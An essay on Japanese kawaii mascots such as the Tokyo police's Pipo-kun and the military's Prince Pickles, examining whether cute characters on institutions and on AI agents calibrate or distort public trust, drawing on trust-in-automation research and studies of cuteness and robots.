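# Cute mascots and trust, from the Tokyo police to AI assistants

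## What kawaii is, and what it means to trust a machine the right amount

Kawaii is the Japanese notion of cuteness. The word covers both the cute quality of a thing, such as a small round toy, and the warm feeling that draws people towards it. Japanese companies and public bodies have long used mascots, characters that represent an organisation or product, to evoke that feeling. The Tokyo police have one called Pipo-kun. In 2026 Meta, OpenAI and other technology companies gave cute characters to AI agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as sending mail or buying things.

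Suppose one of these agents is new on your phone. A round, smiling character bobs on the screen above a button that gives the software access to your mail. Pressing the button could save you a lot of sorting and answering, but it could also let the software send a wrong message in your name or pass private messages to people who should not see them. You have to decide how far to trust the system, and so far you have seen little of it besides the character. Its designers could have put the same face on a reliable system or an unreliable one. Whether such a face brings people's trust closer to what the system deserves depends on how cuteness affects people and on what it means to trust a machine the right amount.

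### The word and the feeling

The psychologist Hiroshi Nittono, in *A Behavioral Science Framework for Understanding Kawaii* (2010), traced the word to *kawayui*, a compound of "face" and "flushing" that described the blush of a bad conscience. In the Middle Ages it meant pitiable, or hard to look at. Out of that pity grew a sense of affection, at first for people in a weak position, and late in the Edo era (roughly the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries) the word lost its sense of pity. Nittono adds that it in principle expresses a superior's feeling for an inferior, though Japanese speakers now also use it to compliment some elderly people.

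The English word "cute" has a different history from "kawaii". It is short for "acute" and once meant shrewd or cunning, as Zoe Fraade-Blanar, who runs a toy company and so has a professional interest in the subject, points out in *‘It’s So Cute I’m Gonna Die!’*. The old sense survives in "don't be cute", a rebuke to someone who is being sly, and it fits the suspicion that a cute design is a trick.

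Kawaii became a mass style in the 1970s. Hello Kitty dates from 1974, and later in the decade students took up cute stationery and a rounded, childish handwriting. Nittono cites Sharon Kinsella's "Cuties in Japan" (1995), among other works, for the view that kawaii is a culture characteristic of Japan. By the 1980s the style dominated the country's popular culture, celebrating childlike qualities such as innocence, gentleness, vulnerability and inexperience. An account in The Conversation links its background to student protest, in which undergraduates refused lectures and read children's comics instead, and says that banks and airlines were exploring cuteness as a strategy by the 1990s. Institutions had adopted a style that some young people had used to distance themselves from institutions. In 2009 the Foreign Ministry appointed three Kawaii Ambassadors from the world of fashion. Characters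 such as Hello Kitty and Pikachu now appear in public safety campaigns and government notices, where, according to Lieber-Milo's *Cuteness and Its Emotional Responses* (2025), they soften messages that would otherwise sound impersonal or authoritarian.

Nittono treats kawaii as an emotion with a biological basis that people everywhere share and a cultural layer that Japan has cultivated more than other countries, while most writing on kawaii explains it by Japanese culture. Nittono's account of what this emotion makes people want has changed. In 2010 Nittono tied it to protecting and nurturing. *The two-layer model of 'kawaii'* (Nittono, 2016) widened this to a motive for watching over and staying with people and objects one likes, with babies as the typical case but not the only one. Most recently, *Understanding of the feeling of "kawaii" and its real-world applications* (Nittono, 2026)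 describes "social approach motivation", a wish to get near something and interact with it. The evidence for this motivation comes mostly from physical reactions. People smile at cute things, including clothes and designs, want to look at them for longer, and lean forward when they see photographs of cute animals.

The shift matters for machines because a wish to get closer has a good deal to do with whether anyone presses the access button, while a wish to protect would have little effect, since a mail program does not need care. Still, there is some reason to think that people separate wanting to get closer to something from relying on it. In 2008 Nittono asked 169 Japanese students to rate three words on thirteen scales. They rated *kawaii* as approachable and familiar, but also as helpless, weak and slow. They rated *kakkoii* ("cool") as dependable, strong and fast. The words did not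 differ on the scale from good to bad. The students were all from one country and rated words, not machines, but the pattern fits a distinction psychologists draw between the two main judgements people make of others, warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they are able).

Cuteness seems to affect perceived warmth more reliably than perceived competence. *Effects of Perceiving Kawaii/Cuteness on Subjective, Behavioral, and Physiological Responses* (Ihara and Nittono, 2025) reviews 86 experimental papers, including work by Xu and colleagues on tourism mascots. In that work, people rated the cute mascots as warmer than the others. They also rated them as more competent in one study, but there was no difference in competence in the next.

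### Baby schema, whimsical cuteness and the cute persona

The best-known kind of cuteness rests on what the ethologist Konrad Lorenz in 1943 called the baby schema, a set of infant-like features that people tend to find cute. Lorenz listed a head large for the body, a high and protruding forehead, large eyes set low in the face, short thick limbs, a plump shape, a soft surface and chubby cheeks. A kitten has nearly all of them. Lorenz thought that these features set off an inborn response of approach and care. Lieber-Milo notes that the list came from intuition. Experimental support came only later, from work such as studies in which researchers altered photographs of infants' faces. Researchers still use the term inconsistently, some for the inborn mechanism and some for the features.

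Whimsical cuteness comes from playfulness rather than from looking like a baby. The term goes back to *So Cute I Could Eat It Up* (Nenkov and Scott, 2014), and the standard example is an ice-cream scoop. In an experiment that Fraade-Blanar describes, students served themselves vanilla ice cream for what they thought was a taste test. Some used a plain red scoop, and others used one shaped like a smiling little woman in a red dress. Those with the whimsical scoop took almost half an ounce more on average, although the plain scoop held more, and they also ate more. Earlier research had found that pictures of baby animals make people more careful, but Nenkov and Scott found that whimsical products made people more indulgent.

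If that difference carried over to software, it would matter whether a company made its character baby-like or whimsical. But findings about ice cream may not apply to a mailbox, and there is much less evidence on whimsical cuteness than on the baby-like kind. Of the 176 experiments in the papers that Ihara and Nittono reviewed, 88 varied the degree of baby schema. Only 21 studied whimsical cuteness, of which 14 compared it with baby-like cuteness and 7 with something neutral.

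An assistant's cute persona consists of the name, look, movement, voice and manner that make it seem cute. It might have a short, soft name, a round picture, a small bounce while it works, a high voice, and messages full of exclamation marks and little apologies. A designer can change any of these features without changing the others. A user might see the picture for a second but encounter the manner of speech in every message for a year, so a result about one feature may not hold for another.

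Research on kawaii, the Japanese notion of cute, in interactive systems has concentrated heavily on looks. *Kawaii Computing* (Wang and Seaborn, 2024) gathered 69 papers on the subject, and visual material was by far the most common object of study. Twelve papers dealt with movement, eight with sound, two with gesture and one with text. With only one paper on text, this literature is hard to apply to chat assistants, whose output is mostly text. The wider literature on cuteness helps a little. Ihara and Nittono's review includes experiments that varied an AI assistant's appearance, voice and wording together, and others that changed only the style of its replies.

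### Trust and its calibration

"I trust it" can mean three things. The speaker may believe that the system means well (warmth), believe that it can do the job (competence), or simply be relying on it. Reliance is a behavior, and people can rely on a system with or without much of either belief.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. The agent may be a machine or another person. Beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the agent, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.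 Another may rely on it mainly because they lack confidence in their own skill. Experiments in which people say they trust a cute assistant therefore don't show whether those people would give it their mail.

In the scheme Lee and See adopt, beliefs about whether a person deserves trust rest on that person's ability, integrity and benevolence. For machines, they translate these into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). So believing that an assistant "means well" amounts to believing that someone made it to serve its user. A record of performance would normally do much to support or correct that belief, but a new user has no such record. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose began with a high level of trust based on that alone. A friendly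 character shown during installation may work similarly, by giving an impression of good purpose before the user has seen the system perform. This is an inference from their account, as they did not study mascots.

A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust. Lee and See's examples are the pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. Trust that falls short is undertrust (they call it distrust), as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined the benefits the mills could have had from them. Trust in an agent with access to mail has to match its safety as well as its skill, because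 an agent that answers every message well might still give the address book to a stranger.

Calibration alone is not enough, because a system is rarely equally good at everything. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

A driver's trust in a navigation app can look perfectly calibrated overall yet have no resolution. Suppose the app picks a sound route on 98% of trips along main roads and 60% of trips along country lanes, and the driver makes both kinds of trip equally often. The app's overall success rate is then 79%. A driver who expects 79% everywhere is right on average, but trusts the app 19 percentage points too little on main roads and 19 too much on country lanes.

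A warier driver might expect 60 everywhere, until a cute character in the app raises that expectation by 19 points. On the main roads, the driver's undertrust falls from 38 points to 19. In the lanes, where the driver's expectation had been exactly right, there are now 19 points of overtrust. The average error is now zero because the two errors cancel out, but their sizes still add up to 38 points, and half of that has moved to the roads where the app is most likely to go wrong. Similarly, a mail agent might be more reliable at sorting newsletters than at paying an invoice from an unfamiliar sender.

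Lee and See describe two ways experience may fail to correct such errors. People can see what automation that carries out actions is capable of only while they rely on it, so someone who distrusts it and leaves it off learns nothing that could change their mind. People also tend to monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. A character that persuades a hesitant user to try an agent could let them learn what the agent can do, but it could also help to make them less watchful over time.

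There are two hypotheses about how cuteness affects wariness, a user's reluctance to use a system, rely on it or give it access. The first is that cuteness removes excessive fear. On this view, people are warier of AI agents than is justified, a cute character removes the excess, and once people have begun to use the agent they can adjust their trust to its record. The second is that cuteness removes warranted fear. If so, wariness is a sensible response to software that can act in a user's name and whose mistakes the user has not yet seen, and the character lowers that wariness without reducing the risk.

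Both hypotheses may be true of the same character, for different users or different tasks. A finding that people like a cute assistant better, or say they trust it more, fits either one. Experiments would be more informative if they compared a cute version with a plain one, varied the system's reliability and the task's risk, and counted how often people still refuse access when they should.

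## How the Tokyo police mascot and others like it soften feared institutions

Japanese institutions presented cute characters to a wary public decades before technology companies gave them to AI agents. The comparison with AI is limited because people in Tokyo can't opt out of the police the way they can delete an assistant. But the police, the military and the nuclear industry have left a record of what they wanted from their characters, and some of their campaigns went wrong in public. People also had more reason to fear some of these institutions than others, so comparing them may help show whether cuteness removes excessive fear or warranted fear.

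### Eyes, ears and an antenna

The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department adopted Pipo-kun in 1987. The mascot is bright orange and looks something like a mouse, with big eyes, big ears and an antenna on its head. "Pipo" combines the English words "people" and "police", and "-kun" is a suffix used for boys. The department spells the name Peopo in English.

*The People's Police* (Schieder, 2015), a historian's account of the department's museum, describes a placard near the entrance that gives the official meanings of the mascot's features. The large eyes see into all corners of the world, the ears catch the voices of the city's residents, and the antenna picks up every movement in society.

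Many people would worry if a police force announced in plain prose that it saw into every corner of the city and tracked all movements in society. Pipo-kun makes the same surveillance powers look endearing. His big eyes belong to the baby schema, his big ears suggest an animal that is paying attention to you, and his antenna could have come off a toy robot. In Schieder's darker reading, all human activity falls under the character's control, "visual, aural, and even antennal".

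Yet the police display this power openly on a placard. The mascot's design can make residents feel looked after when they are being watched. Other forces' mascots have similar features. Kanagawa's gull has wings on its helmet that serve as ears for hearing citizens' voices, according to Gizmodo, and Miyagi's goose holds a sprig of bush clover that doubles as a radio antenna.

A Tokyo Metropolitan Government project (2021) clearly shows the two meanings of watching. Companies put stickers of staring, kabuki-style eyes on the vehicles they send around the city, so that their staff look out for children and old people as they work. One firm planned to put them on about 1,800 vehicles and bicycles. The eyes look stern or kind depending on the viewing angle. The stern ones are for catching crime, and the kind ones, the only type Pipo-kun has, are for watching over everyone "with kindness and warmth".

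The mascot's big ears are more comforting to some people than to others. Someone reporting a burglary wants the police to hear every word, while someone organising a demonstration may not.

### On balloons, but not on summonses

In an early directive, dated 9 May 1988, the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department (警視庁, 1988) told its officers that Pipo-kun existed to deepen the bond with residents and help police work go smoothly. Officers could use the image on business cards, posters, envelopes, banners, balloons and plush toys. They could not use it on warnings, summonses or other documents that exercise police authority, or hang Pipo-kun posters in places subject to police enforcement, such as nightlife businesses. Whenever the character's family (parents, grandparents, a brother and a sister) appeared, Pipo-kun had to have the leading part.

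The directive gives no reason for keeping the mascot off summonses. The police may have thought a cartoon would make a summons look silly, or that appearing on summonses would make the character less appealing. As a result, people see Pipo-kun when the police are offering them something but not when they are demanding something, so anyone who knows the police mainly through the character gets a skewed impression of them.

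Many children encounter the Tokyo police and their mascot, Pipo-kun, at the police museum, whose ground floor is called Peopo Hall. Admission is free, and *Safeguarding Tokyo*, an article on the city government's Tokyo Updates website, puts attendance at 200 to 300 people on weekdays and more than 1,000 on weekend days and holidays. Many of the Japanese visitors come in kindergarten and school groups. Children can borrow police uniforms, which come in three sizes, and sit on a police motorcycle. Upstairs, below a picture of Pipo-kun, a model of the city shows them how accidents and thefts happen.

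The department also makes cartoons about crossing the road, handing in lost property and the dangers of shoplifting. In one that SoraNews24 (2017) describes, a stranger persuades Pipo-kun's little sister to go with him, and Pipo-kun, normally small and orange, turns into a stern, bare-chested, muscular man to find her. The film teaches children a useful rule for when a stranger approaches, which they can follow without having any opinion of the police. They learn the phrase *ika no o-sushi*, "squid sushi", whose syllables stand for five instructions: don't go with the person, don't get into the car, shout, run away at once, and tell an adult.

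The police also use Pipo-kun to reach adults. The autumn 2019 issue of *Kōhō Keishichō* (広報けいしちょう, 2019), the department's newsletter, had a Pipo-kun traffic quiz and offered readers 100 Pipo-kun automatic call recorders. It also advised them to be suspicious of any phone call about money or bank cards. In November 2026 the local news site Akabane Magazine (赤羽マガジン, 2026) announced that the mascot would visit two shopping streets in the north of the city for the Orange Ribbon campaign against child abuse. People also buy Pipo-kun plush toys. When the factory that made them closed in 2024 because its workers had grown old, the remaining toys sold for high prices on online flea markets. Jiji Press' *Sales of Stuffed Peopo, Tokyo Police Mascot, to Be Resumed* reported that a new maker had taken over, with a 23-year-old Pipo-kun fan in charge of the product.

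Most of this seems harmless, and some of it plainly does good. But a case in Nishitokyo, a city in western Tokyo, shows how a friendly character can attract people to a service without making clear what it is for. Volunteers there run "Pipo-kun's Houses", where children can take refuge if they feel unsafe. Two primary-school pupils came to one because they didn't want to go to school. They said they thought they were allowed to come there, and asked the volunteer to let them stay and not to tell the school or their parents.

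The volunteer sympathised, but thought the school and the parents had to know the children were safe, and worried afterwards about having handled it badly. The Nishitokyo children's rights commissioners (西東京市子どもの権利擁護委員, 2022) took up the matter and concluded that adults and children could have different ideas of what a Pipo-kun's House was, which could leave some children unable or unwilling to use one. The children had trusted the house enough to walk in, as the scheme intended, but they were wrong about what would happen next, particularly whom the volunteer would tell.

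The police protect Pipo-kun's image as a company would protect a brand. In December 2022 they charged a married couple with trademark violation for selling unauthorised stickers online. SoraNews24 describes the stickers as showing a character very like Pipo-kun raising a middle finger, with a caption that translates roughly as "imprisonment supreme" and the words "goodbye police" on a bar across the eyes. The couple had sold three designs since autumn 2020 at about 1,000 yen each and made about 80,000 yen, or 590 dollars. An officer found the stickers while on "cyber patrol", browsing websites for crime.

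It was an ordinary trademark case, and online commenters mostly agreed that selling the stickers went too far, even if they were funny. The joke worked because it added prison to a picture that leaves it out. The officer caught the couple by looking into a corner of society, as described on the placard.

### The "people's police" and state violence

The police are among the few bodies that may lawfully use force. The best-known argument about their mascots comes from Sabine Frühstück, a scholar of modern Japan at the University of California, Santa Barbara. She told Quartz that the police have to handle their potential for violence very carefully because Japanese people abhor it in everyday life. Pipo-kun's role is to make such an organisation "look unthreatening, warm, and fuzzy". The character appeals especially to children but also works as public relations for adults.

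All 47 of Japan's prefectural police forces have a mascot. Their stated aims are milder than Frühstück's account of them, but compatible with it. The Kyoto Prefectural Police (京都府警察, 2016) tell officers to use theirs to build a force that residents trust and feel close to. The Akita Prefectural Police have two mascots. Mamoru-kun, from 1989, takes his name from the word for "protect", and Ai-chan, added in 2006, has a name that expresses the wish that people in the prefecture will love her.

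Schieder traces the ideal behind Pipo-kun's name, a "people's police", to Kawaji Toshiyoshi, whom the museum honours as the founder of Japan's modern police. In an 1876 textbook, Kawaji described the nation as a family in which the government is the parents, the people are the children and the police are the nurse. A nurse is kind, but she doesn't answer to the children. The mascot's name sounds more equal because it merges the people and the police into one word, but this leaves little room for the possibility that they might want different things.

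In the 1950s, politicians in Japan's parliament complained that police used violence against strikers and protesters and confiscated news photographs of labour disputes. In 1960, huge crowds protested against the revision of the security treaty with the United States, and a student, Kanba Michiko, died in the clashes. Many people saw her as a martyr of state violence, while others blamed the demonstrators. According to Schieder, the museum covers these protests with a single photograph, captioned as police protecting the parliament from "screaming" demonstrators. It gives more space to a police officer who died in a confrontation with students at Nihon University in 1968.

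Schieder quotes Nakano Bunmon, a member of the ruling conservative party, who told a parliamentary hearing in November 1958 about having believed everything during the war. Nakano said that the people who said "just trust us" during the war had led the country astray, and could not trust the police now that they were saying it too. Nakano objected that the police were asking for trust before they had done anything to earn it, but did not claim that they were as bad as the wartime police. The same objection applies to a mascot, because the police would have had the same Pipo-kun whether they behaved well or badly.

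Pipo-kun's friendly image is partly accurate. Tokyo's officers give directions from small police boxes on street corners, crime is low, and Frühstück herself says that the police are polite and on good terms with their neighbourhoods. But Japanese police can also hold a suspect for up to 23 days without charge, and critics accuse them of using force to obtain confessions. Quartz concludes that the mascot directs attention away from these facts.

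The problem, then, is how well people separate their trust in one thing the police do from their trust in another. A resident could be right both to trust an officer with a lost wallet and to want a lawyer present in the interview room. A character that conveys general warmth, and that the police keep off every summons, doesn't help people tell the two situations apart. Frühstück's argument is strongest on this point. It is weaker as a claim about what the public comes to believe, because it rests on reading the images and the institutions' aims, and she did not measure anyone's trust.

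### Prince Pickles and the case for an army

The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, had a harder image to soften than the police, which almost everyone agrees are necessary. The constitution renounces war, people had bad memories of the imperial army, and many doubted that the country should have armed forces at all.

Prince Pickles, the mascot of Japan's Self-Defense Forces, has a small body, a big round head and big round eyes. Frühstück (2009), in *To Protect Japan's Peace We Need Guns and Rockets*, dates his comic books to the early 1990s, although some newspaper and magazine accounts place him around 2007. The earlier date puts the comics close to 1993, when the Defense Agency set up a department to train officers in public relations as troops left for a mission in Cambodia. The comics were part of a wider campaign designed by Dentsu, one of Japan's largest advertising companies.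 Public relations officers told Frühstück that the characters appealed to people partly because they looked cute.

The first book, whose published edition is from 1995, is a fairy tale meant to show that even a country at peace needs an army. The prince lives in the peaceful Paprika Kingdom and thinks its Defense Force is pointless, since there has been no war for a hundred years. His father sends him travelling to change his mind. In neighbouring Broccoli Kingdom, which has kept only a border police, he falls in love with Parsley, the village head's daughter. The ruler of the Evil Empire next door has eaten his country's winter food and decides to steal another country's. His soldiers wreck the village and carry Parsley off. The prince takes command of Paprika's forces, drives the invaders back and ends up with Parsley. He no longer thinks the Defense Force is pointless, and Broccoli Kingdom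 decides to form an army of its own.

The comic makes an argument that readers can examine, unlike a picture on a balloon. Some of it is reasonable, as weak countries do get invaded. But the comic is a fairy tale, and its facts were chosen to suit the argument. The doubter is naive, the enemy is a glutton, and no character objects to an army because of what the country's last one did. Frühstück observes that the comic avoids any direct reference to the Japanese nation, so the actual dispute, about a real army with a history, never comes up. Prince Pickles starts out with an opinion many Japanese readers hold and grows out of it, which makes that opinion look childish.

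The forces aimed their softest image at people they expected to be ignorant, uninterested or hostile, who also had the most reason to want a full account. They did not rely on cuteness with supporters. Each year more than 50,000 people, mostly male and already sympathetic, watch a live-fire demonstration with tanks, missiles and combat helicopters at the foot of Mount Fuji, though stalls there also sold Prince Pickles dolls next to model tanks.

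When Japanese troops left for Iraq in 2004, in a deployment that divided the country, the prince went with them, according to Time's *Sayonara, Samurai*. The Japan Times (2007) described pictures of him posing in front of tanks, climbing down ropes from helicopters and shaking hands with smiling Iraqis. At about that time, the psychiatrist Rika Kayama said the authorities found it easier and less threatening to use characters to win acceptance "rather than explain the facts", as quoted by Quartz.

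American forces in Japan later borrowed the method. *AMPO in Crisis?* (Frühstück, 2010) examines a comic they published for the fiftieth anniversary of the security treaty, printing 100,000 copies. A boy in a bunny hood, who stands for the United States, explains the alliance to a Japanese girl while killing cockroaches in her kitchen. In an early draft he had a huge hammer, but the public relations office thought it looked too aggressive and had the artist replace it with a rolled-up newspaper. The comic includes correct figures on the two countries' economies and their contributions to the United Nations, but leaves out the mass protests against the treaty and the burden the bases place on Okinawa.

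The practice has continued at Yokota Air Base and the Yokosuka naval base, which use mascots to connect with local communities. Robson (2026), reporting for the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, describes Yokota's smiling cargo plane and the raccoon dog in a sailor suit that has represented Yokosuka since 2020.

Spremberg (2023), in *Go for it, future Self-Defense Officer!*, analysed the 14 comics that Japan's Defense Ministry published for its children's website between 2006 and 2019. The first two used time travel and fantasy, probably to avoid showing Japanese soldiers. From about 2008, the comics showed soldiers talking to children about their equipment and missions. Judging by the main characters' ages, Spremberg thinks the comics are mainly for primary-school pupils of eleven or twelve. The comics contain far more information about the forces than Prince Pickles did. But Spremberg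 finds that they also play on children's insecurities about age and gender and turn war into a game, so a more realistic portrayal of an institution can still be unfair.

### Pluto-kun and the tritium character

The nuclear industry used cute characters to make claims about a physical danger. People can check those claims in ways they cannot check whether the police are kind.

Pluto-kun was the mascot of the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, the state body developing plutonium as a reactor fuel. He was a small cartoon boy in a helmet marked "Pu", the symbol for plutonium. In a promotional video from 1993, the year a controversial shipment of plutonium reached Japan from France, he assures viewers that his reputation is undeserved. A boy in the video drinks a glass of water containing plutonium, and viewers learn that nearly all of it would pass through the body. The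 video drew protests in Japan and an objection from Hazel O'Leary, the United States energy secretary.

The claim about drinking is partly true, since the gut absorbs very little plutonium. Breathing it in is far more dangerous, because fine particles can lodge in the lungs and irradiate the tissue around them for years, which raises the risk of cancer. The makers of the video gave the most comforting answer by focusing on the glass of water. The cute figure and the selective fact were both reassuring, and a viewer who believed them would have feared plutonium less than its properties warrant. Of all these cases, Pluto-kun best fits the second hypothesis, that cuteness removes fear that people are right to have.

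The tritium character is harder to judge. On 13 April 2021 the Japanese government decided to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the sea. The treatment removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The same day, the Reconstruction Agency, which oversees recovery from the 2011 disaster, published a leaflet and a video that showed tritium as a cute character. Critics, many of them in Fukushima, said this made light of a serious matter. The agency withdrew the material the next day and later republished the leaflet without the character.

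This time the information was broadly right. Tritium emits weak radiation, it occurs naturally in rain and tap water, and nuclear plants around the world discharge it. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the release plan met international safety standards. If accuracy were all that mattered, the character would have been a good way to calm an exaggerated fear.

But people on the Fukushima coast had concerns besides radiation. Fishing cooperatives feared that customers would stop buying their catch, whatever the measurements showed. In 2015 the government and the plant's operator had also promised them not to dispose of the water without the understanding of those concerned, and the cooperatives were still opposed. A smiling drop of tritium addressed neither concern, and a cuter character probably would not have helped, because the dispute was over livelihoods and a broken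 promise rather than a lack of knowledge.

Japanese authorities have used mascots for frightening subjects without any such reaction. Smithsonian Magazine reported that during the Covid-19 pandemic many existing characters appeared on signs reminding people to wear masks and keep their distance. In 2017 the Tokyo police introduced Stoppo-kun, a character that uses plays and quizzes to teach people to recognise fraud. *Gundam Designer's New Police Mascot Resembles Iron Leaguer Characters* (Sherman, 2017) reports that the designer, Kunio Ōkawara, known for the robots of the *Gundam* cartoons, wanted a figure that people could feel affection for but that could also fight fraud. Pluto-kun's sponsor had produced the danger and wanted people to worry about it less, whereas the sponsors of these two campaigns wanted people to take a danger seriously, and the cute characters made their warnings easier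 to listen to.

### Jingjing and Chacha

In January 2006 the police in Shenzhen, a city in southern China, introduced two big-eyed cartoon officers, a man called Jingjing and a woman called Chacha. Together the names make *jingcha*, the Chinese word for police. The pair appeared on websites and forums in the city, and users who clicked on them were taken to an internet police page where they could ask questions about the law.

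The characters answered questions, but the police said openly that they were mainly meant to remind users that the internet was not beyond the law and that officers were watching, so that people would control their own behavior. One official said the characters' main function was to intimidate.

The Shenzhen police used cute characters to keep a certain amount of fear in place. A uniformed officer on every web page might have driven people away or made them angry, but the cartoon officers Jingjing and Chacha could stay on the screen all day. Their message that the police were watching was also true. Jingjing and Chacha do rather well on the test that Pluto-kun fails, and users knew more about the surveillance than they would have without the characters.

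Users who thought the internet police had too much power had no safe way to say so, and a chat window with a cartoon officer did not give them one. In 2005 a Chinese court had sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending a foreign website an account of the government's instructions to the press. In Japan, by contrast, residents forced a government agency to drop its tritium character within a day, and scholars and journalists have written rudely about Pipo-kun and Prince Pickles for years. Their criticism gives people information about the institutions that does not depend on the mascots. Where people can find and discuss such information, a cute character has less power to mislead them. Accurate information from the institution itself, as in Shenzhen, does not make up for a lack of independent information.

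A Philippine example shows that a police mascot can be a poor guide to what the force is about to do. On 1 August 2016 the national police presented PO1 Bato, a bald officer in full uniform named after their chief, Ronald dela Rosa. Philstar's *PO1 Bato mascot to bring cops closer to kids* (2016) reported that the mascot danced at the flag-raising ceremony and would visit schools and communities. The force had just begun President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs, in which police went on to kill thousands of people.

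### Whether mascots change trust in the police

No published study seems to isolate the effect of a mascot on trust in the police. In their own documents, police forces describe what they hope mascots will achieve. Sales of plush toys show that people like Pipo-kun, but someone can like the toy and still distrust the Tokyo police.

Nittono told Quartz he doubts that a mascot directly makes people more obedient to the authority behind it. He finds it plausible that people get a better impression of the authority and take more interest in its activities. He also finds it plausible that obedience may become somewhat more likely, because people usually prefer a familiar group to strangers. This is an informed guess, and the effect it describes is slow and indirect.

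Good evidence on whether mascots increase trust in the police would be hard to get now. Every prefecture has a mascot, so there is no force without one to compare. People who visit the museum or follow the character may already have trusted the police. Comparing Tokyo before and after 1987 would not separate the mascot's effect from that of other changes, including changes in crime and police conduct. However, forces adopted their characters at different times, Tokyo in 1987, Akita in 1989 and Miyagi in 1992. Prefectural surveys from those years, if they exist, might show whether trust rose earlier in the prefectures that adopted mascots earlier.

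A more direct test would be an experiment in which researchers give people the same police leaflet with or without Pipo-kun, then ask whether they would report a theft, let an officer search their bag without a warrant, or answer questions without a lawyer. If the mascot made people more willing to report the theft but didn't change the other two answers, it would be removing a fear that does no good. If it made them more willing to do all three, it would be leading them to give up some of their legal protection.

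## How a cute face lowers fear

A cute character might make something less frightening in several steps. Someone who sees a large head and big eyes may feel a little warmth, want to get closer to the thing or look after it, and then find it less threatening. Psychologists have tested many of these steps, but nobody seems to have tested them with a police leaflet. Researchers have shown many times that certain features look cute and feel pleasant, but they have much less evidence that these features reduce fear.

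### Features that look cute and feel pleasant

Early support for the baby schema came from simplified drawings, or from photographs of different babies, who also differed in hair, eye color and symmetry. In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009) avoided these problems by altering photographs of the same babies. They measured 40 photographs to find the normal range of six facial measurements, such as the height of the forehead relative to the rest of the face. Then they made two new versions of 17 of the babies' faces. One version had a rounder face, a higher forehead, larger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth, and the other had the opposite features. They kept every measurement within two standard deviations of the average so that each picture still looked like a real baby.

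Sixty-two American students rated how cute the 51 faces were. They found the babies with exaggerated features cutest, then the unaltered ones, then those with reduced features. Since little else about each baby had changed, the proportions must have caused the difference. Women and men gave similar ratings. The students were all about nineteen and the babies were all white. The team could not alter chubby cheeks or the curve of the forehead, which are hard to measure in a photograph. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, add that most such studies show faces from the front, although Lorenz drew his examples in profile.

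The effect carries over to objects. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn’t It Cute*, made the fronts of cars more baby-like, for instance by enlarging the headlights. Their 57 participants reacted more positively to these cars than to the originals, in both their ratings and their facial muscle activity, and did so again on a second viewing. In *Beyond the baby schema* (2026), people in Japan and the United States rated objects with baby-like features as far cuter than those without.

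Cute things without a baby face can also produce the pleasant feeling. In 2017 Nittono and Ihara showed twenty female students neutral pictures and two kinds of kawaii pictures, one of babies and animals and the other of things such as desserts and accessories. The students rated both kinds of kawaii picture as more pleasant than the neutral ones, used their smiling muscles more when they saw them, and looked at them longer on a second viewing. They smiled most at the babies and animals. Muscle activity is useful evidence because people may call a picture pleasant just to be polite, but the sample was small and included no men.

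### Feelings about 251 robots

Unlike babies and desserts, robots are machines that might do something unwelcome. In *The 'Aww' Factor*, Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026) asked people how they felt about all 251 robots in a research database of standardised photographs of robots with human-like features. Each participant rated one of five groups of 50 or 51 robots.

In the first of two online surveys, 156 people rated how cute each robot was and how strongly it made them feel nine emotions. Five of these made up a positive emotion score (positive, sympathetic, calm, delighted and interested), and four made up a negative emotion score (alert, distressed, disturbed and irritated). In the second survey, 152 other people rated how much they would like to care for each robot and how likely they would be to help or protect it. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

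The team averaged the ratings for each robot and calculated the correlations between the averages, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Robots rated as cuter aroused more positive emotion (0.94), less negative emotion (−0.77) and a stronger wish to take care of them (0.77). That wish was also stronger for robots that aroused more positive emotion (0.78) and weaker for robots that aroused more negative emotion (−0.71).

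Perugia and colleagues then used a path analysis to estimate how much of the link between a robot's cuteness and caretaking, people's desire to look after it, ran through their emotions. A robot that was one point cuter scored about 0.56 points higher on positive emotion, and each extra point of positive emotion went with 0.49 points more caretaking. Multiplying the two gives 0.27 points of caretaking through positive emotion. A robot one point cuter also scored 0.43 points lower on negative emotion, and each point less of negative emotion went with 0.32 points more caretaking, which adds 0.14. The remaining 0.21 of the 0.62-point total went through neither emotion. If the model is right, cute robots make people want to look after them more by making them feel good than by easing bad feelings.

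The analysis can't show that the model is right, because a model with as many adjustable numbers as relationships to explain will fit any data perfectly. It would have fitted just as well with one arrow reversed, so that people call a robot cute because it makes them feel good. A correlation of 0.94 is so high that the questions about cuteness and positive emotion may have measured nearly the same thing, a general liking for the robot. The caretaking result is less open to this problem because different people supplied those ratings.

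Also, no one altered the robots to make them more or less cute, as Glocker and colleagues had done with pictures of babies, so the robots that look cute may differ from the rest in other ways. A small, toy-like robot, for example, might seem both cute and too weak to hurt anyone. If its weakness is what puts people at ease, a cute face on a powerful machine would not have the same effect.

Averages also hide how much people disagree. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of one person's cuteness rating was only 0.225, while the reliability of the average from a group of about thirty was 0.899, because averaging cancels out most individual tastes. The study therefore gives a good idea of which robots a group will find cute, but a poor idea of how any one person will react.

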